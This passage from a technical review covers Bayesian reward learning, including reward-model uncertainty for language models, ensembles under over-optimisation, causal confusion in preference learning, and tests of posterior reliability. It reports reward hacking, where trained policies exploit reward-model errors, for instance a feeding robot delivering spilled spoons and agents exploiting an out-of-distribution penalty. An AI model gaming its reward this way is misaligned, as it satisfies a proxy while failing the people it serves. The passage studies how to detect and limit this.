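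Each network in the ensemble learns its own features, so the ensemble's spread includes some uncertainty about the encoder, an advantage that a single Bayesian REX chain lacks.

### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that scores a response to a prompt and learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. In a common design, the score is w·z(x, y), where z is a list of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the prompt x and the response y. The design assumes that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Bayesian REX has the same form, with game runs in place of responses.

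The same sampler could therefore draw w, though it would need gradient-based proposals to handle thousands of weights. With 62,000 comparisons and 4,096 numbers in z, computing the likelihood once takes about 250 million multiplications, which is little work for a graphics processor.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four cheaper methods. Two are ensembles: one trains several small networks on the same frozen z, and the other trains several sets of small adjustments to the language model itself. A third uses dropout. The fourth, the Laplace approximation, finds the most probable w and fits a normal distribution around it. The inverse of that distribution's covariance is

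H = Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ belong to the preferred and rejected responses, p is the predicted probability of the observed choice, and λ is now the strength of the prior. The uncertainty in the score of a response is then √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

For the robot, with β = 1 and a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the supervisor's first ranking lowers the standard deviation of w₁ from 1 to 0.75 and leaves that of w₂ at 1. The Laplace approximation therefore correctly shows more uncertainty about w₂ than about w₁, but it is symmetric, so it can't reproduce a skewed posterior.

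To save computation, *RewardUQ* followed earlier work and left out the factor p(1 − p). This factor is never above 0.25, so leaving it out makes every comparison count at least four times as much as it should. In the robot example, the standard deviation of w₁ falls to 0.45 instead of 0.75. A comparison predicted with 99 percent confidence counts about 100 times as much as it should. The designer can widen all the intervals by a constant to compensate for the average error, but this doesn't correct for the differences between comparisons.

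*RewardUQ* trained the models on up to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of preference judgments. The Laplace approximation had the highest score in most settings, but a set of small networks scored higher when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep z frozen did much better when the underlying language model had already been trained as a reward model, as one would expect if a generic z lacks some necessary features.

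*RewardUQ* examined calibration in detail for two models. Their predicted probabilities had an average calibration error below 0.1, and their confidence limits had an error below 0.01. The error for the limits counts only violations, so extremely wide limits would have an error of zero. *RewardUQ* therefore ranks methods by a separate score, which is higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident wrong ones. All these measures are averages over ordinary responses, so they don't measure accuracy on the unusual responses that a search for high rewards is likely to find.

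### Uncertainty under optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when a system finds responses that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. *RewardUQ* did not test for it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which Laplace-based reward models reduced over-optimisation in best-of-n selection, where the system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

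Engineers usually combine the members of an ensemble in one of three ways, which Hahami and colleagues list as the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The minimum and the penalised mean can help only where the members disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the errors that the members share. If J members have errors of variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, their mean has an error of variance

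σ²[1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J].

As J grows, this variance falls only to ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. In a test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't measure the part of the error they share. If a response's true quality were higher by some amount h and every member's error were lower by h, the scores would be the same, and so would the disagreement. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as a verified answer. The same limit applies to MCMC draws that share an encoder.

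Searching over more responses makes the remaining error in their average scores more harmful. Suppose the designer generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, and the error in each average has variance v. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab show that the search raises the expected overestimate of the chosen response's score by at most √(2v log K). For K = 32, this bound is 2.6 standard deviations of the error.

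One experiment tested ensembles on primary-school maths problems, where a program can check the answers. For each of 120 test problems, five reward models scored 32 answers from a small language model. Averaging all five picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than using one model, and reduced the overstatement by 0.107 on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. Penalising disagreement hardly helped further, picking a correct answer for 13 problems compared with 12 for the plain mean, although 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer among the 32. The test was small and unusually hard, since the language model solved only 3 percent of the problems on a typical attempt, but it gives little support for penalising disagreement as a defence.

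Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, weight the members of an ensemble according to evidence. Their reward models estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will end in a correct answer, so they don't use the Bradley–Terry model. To get that evidence, a language model completes a partial solution N times, and a program counts the K correct completions. Member m, which predicted a success rate rₘ, then gets a weight proportional to

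rₘᴷ(1 − rₘ)ᴺ⁻ᴷ.

Suppose three members predict 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and five of eight completions are correct. Their weights become 0.09, 0.78 and 0.13, and the weighted prediction is 0.59. For new problems, a separate network predicts the weights. The method then multiplies each weight by exp(−rₘ/τ), which favours lower predictions and closely resembles the entropic risk measure. With τ = 0.5, the weighted prediction in this example falls to 0.55.

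The second step addresses a systematic error. Qiao and colleagues found that reward models overestimate success when the language model finishing the solution is weaker than the one used in training. They report that the full method gave more accurate estimates and better final answers on problems that combine text and images. But a weighted average can't fall below the lowest member's prediction, so if every member's prediction is too high, reweighting can't fully correct the error.

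### Choosing a method

For ranked runs with a frozen encoder, sampling takes only minutes, so an approximation would save little time and could make tail estimates less accurate. For demonstrated actions in a small environment, the designer should also sample if the decision depends on VaR or CVaR, using ValueWalk when every state has its own reward and PolicyWalk when a few weights determine all the rewards. QVIRL suits larger tasks when the aim is to find a good average policy or choose the next question to ask. Before relying on its tail estimates, the designer should compare them with ValueWalk's on a smaller version of the task. An ensemble is most useful when the designer is unsure of the features.

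| Method | Data needed | Cost | Uncertainty captured | Largest problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | Demonstrated actions and a model of the environment | 246 seconds per effective draw at 144 states | Full posterior over rewards | 144-state gridworld in the speed test |
| ValueWalk | Demonstrated actions, plus a model or recorded transitions | 0.77 seconds per effective draw at 144 states; 2–19 hours for control tasks | Full posterior, including skew and correlations | Lunar Lander |
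| AVRIL | Demonstrated actions | 1–5 minutes for control tasks | Rewards only, and much too narrow | Two Atari games from pixels, with a poor result on Pong |
| QVIRL | Demonstrated actions, preferably with other recorded transitions | 2–15 minutes for small tasks; 1.5–7 hours for Atari | Good intervals for single states, weaker tails for policies | Two Atari games from pixels |
| Bayesian REX | Ranked runs | 5 minutes for 100,000 draws, after pre-training | Last-layer weights for one encoder | Five Atari games from pixels |
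| Ensemble | Ranked runs or comparisons | One training run per member | Differences between members, including their encoders if trained separately | Small networks on language models of up to 32 billion parameters |
| Dropout | Ranked runs or comparisons | One training run | A spread set largely by the dropout rate | Language models of up to 4 billion parameters |
| Laplace approximation | Comparisons | One fit and one matrix inversion | Last-layer weights near the best fit, with symmetric tails | Language models of up to 32 billion parameters |

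## Testing whether the posterior can be trusted

Once a chain has converged, its draws represent the posterior the designer defined. If the features, the likelihood or the prior is wrong, a longer chain estimates the wrong posterior more precisely, while R-hat and the effective sample size still look acceptable. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) points out that a 95 percent interval from a misspecified model may not contain the true value 95 percent of the time.

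### A missing feature

Suppose the robot's detour runs through a ward, where by day it passes close to six people, which the supervisor dislikes. The true weights are 0.64 for a delivery, −0.60 for a wet stretch and −0.48 for a close pass, but the designer's model has only the first two features.

| | Direct route | Detour at night | Detour by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, wet stretches, close passes | 5, 4, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 6 |
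| True return | 0.80 | 2.56 | −0.32 |

The supervisor compares the two routes ten times, always at night when the ward is empty, and prefers the detour every time. In the two-feature model, the detour has regret only under draws where w₁ + 4w₂ is positive. With β = 1, the likelihood of the ten rankings is 1/(1 + exp(w₁ + 4w₂))¹⁰. Under a uniform prior on the circle, only about six draws in 100,000 give the detour any regret. The 0.95 VaR of its regret is therefore zero however many draws the designer takes, even though its true regret by day is 1.12.

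The night-time rankings don't reveal this fault, because two features are enough to predict them, but daytime rankings would. If the supervisor also prefers the direct route ten times by day, the same difference in feature counts, (1, 4), occurs with opposite results. If a draw gives the direct route probability p, the likelihood of all 20 rankings is p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰. This is highest at p = ½, so even the best weights predict no better than a coin toss.

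The detour is better by 1.76 at night and worse by 1.12 by day, but the posterior still narrows. It puts w₁ + 4w₂ within about 0.9 of zero with 95 percent probability, which could be mistaken for good evidence that the routes are nearly equal.

### A feature that accompanies good behaviour

A model can also include a feature that correlates with success but doesn't cause it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can mistake running right for the goal, which is to get the coin.

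Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in three simulated tasks where a robot arm had to reach a target, bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They trained an expert on a known reward, added random actions to produce runs of varying quality, and ranked the runs by that reward. A neural network then learned a single reward function from all 52,326 pairs of 324 runs. They tested this function on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

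| Task | Test accuracy on rankings | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned return of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that in every task the learned reward gave a higher return to the policy that failed more often, so poor policy training was not the cause.

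In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. Moving it forward therefore reduced both the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the head. In Reacher, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speed greatly improved Reacher but could not fix the feeding task, because the misleading feature there was relevant.

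Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the reward network. The robot's feeding success fell from 97 to 4 percent because it brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without seeing the food, so the remaining information was enough to do the task but not to learn its reward.

They did not sample a posterior. Doing so might have given some warning. If the features include both the distance and the signed difference, many mixtures of the two fit the rankings. The draws then differ in how they reward positions behind the head, and some give the policy a low return. But if a frozen encoder has kept only the signed difference, every draw has the same error.

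### A policy that leaves the data

These failures became serious only when a policy optimised the learned reward and reached states that the ranked runs had not covered. Tien and colleagues measured the effect with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. Rewards learned from noisy rankings were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect rankings over the training states, but further from it over the states that the trained policies visited.

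The designer can look for this sign without knowing the true reward by comparing the policy's feature counts with those of the ranked runs. If the robot recorded close passes, six by the policy would be a clear warning when no ranked run had any. With learned features, the designer can compare the distributions of visited states.

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for reaching states that differed from the training states, but performance became even worse. The penalty was an estimate of how large the difference was, and the agent exploited errors in that estimate as well.

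### A wrong model of how people choose

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour are harmless when data are unlimited. Under the softmax model of Bayesian IRL, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if the sole error is a wrong β. A regret bound for an arbitrary policy needs at least this correct ranking. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator tolerates no error.

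No standard model is robust to a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, on a scale from 0, where the two rewards order all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount, they can construct a case where the distance is about 0.5 or more. A distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards after standardisation.

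Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the person discounts by 0.90, and the true reward includes a shaping term 0.90ψ(s′) − ψ(s), with ψ as large as 1,000. This term does not affect the person's behaviour. A designer who assumes 0.91 would instead expect 0.91ψ(s′) − ψ(s) to leave behaviour unchanged. The difference is 0.01ψ(s′), which can reach 10 per step and outweigh an ordinary reward. This is a worst case, and limiting the reward to a short list of state features with weights of fixed size rules out many such rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards could weaken their negative results, provided the true reward remains in the restricted set.

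The finding that a wrong β is harmless seems to conflict with Brown and Niekum's experiment, in which regret bounds failed when β was too high. One reason for the difference is that real data are limited, so β affects the width of the posterior. Another is that the weights have a fixed size. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that a wrong β is equivalent to rescaling the reward, provided the result is still within the allowed size, and fixed-size weights can't be rescaled.

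If the weights must have unit length, assuming the wrong β can reverse which of two routes the learned reward prefers. Suppose a supervisor with β = 1 has weights of 0.8 per delivery and −0.6 per wet stretch, and ranks unlimited pairs of routes. In half the pairs, one route has two more deliveries and the same number of wet stretches. In the other half, one route has one more delivery and four more wet stretches. A designer who assumes β = 10 would need weights of (0.08, −0.06) to match the choices, but these are shorter than unit length. The best-fitting unit vector is about (0.96, −0.28), which cuts the penalty for a wet stretch from 0.75 of a delivery to 0.30. Compared with a dry detour, a route with two more deliveries and four wet stretches is truly worse by 0.8, but the fitted reward rates it better by 0.8.

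Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, despite first proving a negative result for tasks with continuous actions. For any data set, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly like the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. However, this person's behaviour differs from the model's at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

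They then assumed that the log-probability of each action curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameters θ vary. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in θ is at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's.

Improving the model of the person therefore lowers this limit on the error, but the limit can still be loose. If the person is wrong about the environment's transition probabilities by a total of Δ, the divergence is at most 2|A|RmaxΔ/(1 − γ)². With five actions, rewards up to 1 and a discount of 0.9, this bound is 1,000Δ.

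The experiments gave better results than this limit suggests. In three gridworlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, or cared too much about immediate rewards. In Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward stayed small when the assumed model of the person was nearly right. Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model moved from near-optimal flying towards a policy cloned from these flights.

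This is evidence that ordinary human errors are less harmful than the worst cases. But each experiment had only one unknown number, the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the data could identify it. A posterior over 64 weights, inferred from 12 ranked runs, can be wrong in many more ways. Skalse and Abate also object that two rewards can have similar parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders.

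Large errors in the model of the person seriously harm inference. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming softmax choices made inference much worse in random decision problems and in a driving task. Assuming the right kind of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, was often enough, even with the wrong parameter.

A wrong model of the person often leaves a pattern in the prediction errors. For example, if the supervisor mainly remembers how a run ended, the errors may be concentrated in long runs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier models of human error assume a fixed policy. If the demonstrator was still learning, early and late demonstrations will support different rewards, so they are worth fitting separately.

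### Tests to run before relying on a bound

The designer first tests the sampler on simulated data, which can expose a fault before anyone collects more rankings. Each repetition draws a true w from the prior, simulates rankings of the actual pairs of runs with the assumed β, and runs the sampler. Over 200 repetitions, the 90 percent interval for w₁ + 4w₂ should contain the true value about 180 times, with a standard deviation of about four. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) explains that a correct posterior has correct coverage when the data come from its own model, so a shortfall indicates a fault in the computation. If a normal posterior is half as wide as it should be, its 90 percent intervals contain the true value only 59 percent of the time, and its 95 percent upper limits are above the true value only 79 percent of the time.

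Good coverage here does not show that the model fits real people, because the same model generated the data. A sampler that just returns the prior also gets good coverage, so the designer should check that the intervals shrink as rankings accumulate. To measure how quickly coverage falls when the model is wrong in a particular way, a second round can simulate a less reliable supervisor, or one who cares about a feature that the sampler lacks.

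The next test is to predict real rankings that the sampler has not used. The designer should hold out whole runs, because two pairs that share a run are not independent. With 12 runs, holding out three leaves 36 pairs for sampling and 30 for testing. For each test pair, the designer averages the predicted probability over the draws. About 80 percent of the rankings predicted with 80 percent probability should be correct. This test can detect a poor β, a wrong model of choice or a missing feature that varies between the runs. It would not have detected the robot's missing feature if all the rankings came from the night. Tien and colleagues' rewards also passed a similar test, and in their noise experiments some rewards with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5 percent.

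Repeating the analysis with several values of β and several priors shows how much the bound depends on them. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) similarly multiplied the weight of the data by factors from a quarter to four in a deliberately wrong statistical model. Lower weights made the intervals too wide, and higher weights made them miss the best-fitting value too often. The effect differed between parameters, so a single weight, or a single β, may not make every interval accurate.

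The prior also needs to be varied, like β. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains that under a wrong prior, some false hypotheses will often get high posterior probability. If the safety decision changes within the plausible range of β or priors, the data don't determine it. Even a decision that stays the same could still be wrong, because every version of the model uses the same features.

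The robot's designer can address that weakness by adding close passes as a feature. With a uniform prior on the sphere and the same ten night-time rankings, about 17 percent of the draws then give the daytime detour some regret, and the 0.95 VaR rises from zero to about 2.1, above the true regret of 1.12. This requires no new data, but somebody has to think of the feature. Extra features can also do harm, as they did in Reacher when the network learned a single reward. In a posterior, an irrelevant feature tends to loosen the bound instead, which is usually the safer error.

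Finally, the designer should train a policy on the learned reward and have a person rank its runs against the original ones. This is the only one of these tests that collects human judgments in the states the new policy reaches. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward had an average return, under that reward, 153 higher than the competent policy's. With β = 1, one human ranking that contradicted such a margin would practically rule the reward out. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added just two ranked runs, and the idle policy's predicted return fell below that of every other policy.

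The designer has to repeat this test after retraining, because the new policy may exploit a different error. A few runs will also miss rare events. If the behaviour could be dangerous, the person should judge simulated runs.

### How far the remedies work

One remedy is to infer β along with the weights. In the robot example with ten night-time and ten daytime rankings, the rankings are about 11 times as probable with β near zero as with β = 1, averaged over all directions of w. The sampler therefore shifts towards low β, and the posterior stays wide instead of narrowing around a tie. But a low β could equally mean that the supervisor was careless. If all the rankings come from the night, their consistency favours a high β, which makes the false bound of zero look even more certain. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both a person's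 reward and their way of choosing from the same data.

Some methods check how well the available rewards explain the person's input, and flag any input that none of them can explain. This would catch the contradiction between day and night, but it would miss the same errors when the data are consistent.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the single β with one for each feature. A person carrying coffee may keep the cup upright but pay little attention to a nearby laptop, so β is high for tilt and near zero for distance to the laptop. Standard inference would give distance to the laptop little weight in the reward. Their method measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the demonstrator did or did not care about that feature. High variation suggests neglect or indifference, so the robot names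 the feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched its current behaviour. These changes are small on a scale where 1 is the full range of the test runs. The study also did not test the detection step, because the robot always named the right feature.

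A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), corrects the posterior before asking for rankings. It fits a normal distribution to Metropolis–Hastings draws and keeps that distribution for well-demonstrated features. It makes the prior flat for neglected features and pulls the weights of apparently irrelevant ones towards zero. In simulation, this improved the normalised reward over the standard method by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. In a second study, 12 people each answered ten questions per task. Both the corrected prior and telling people which feature to consider significantly improved the learned reward.

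In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of directing attention peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to trade that feature off against the others. Merker and colleagues also warn that a wrong diagnosis carries over into the corrected prior.

Both methods need a list of candidate features. Even if that list had included close passes, the methods might not have helped the delivery robot, because no night-time run had any. A feature that never varies can look like one that the demonstrator controlled carefully.
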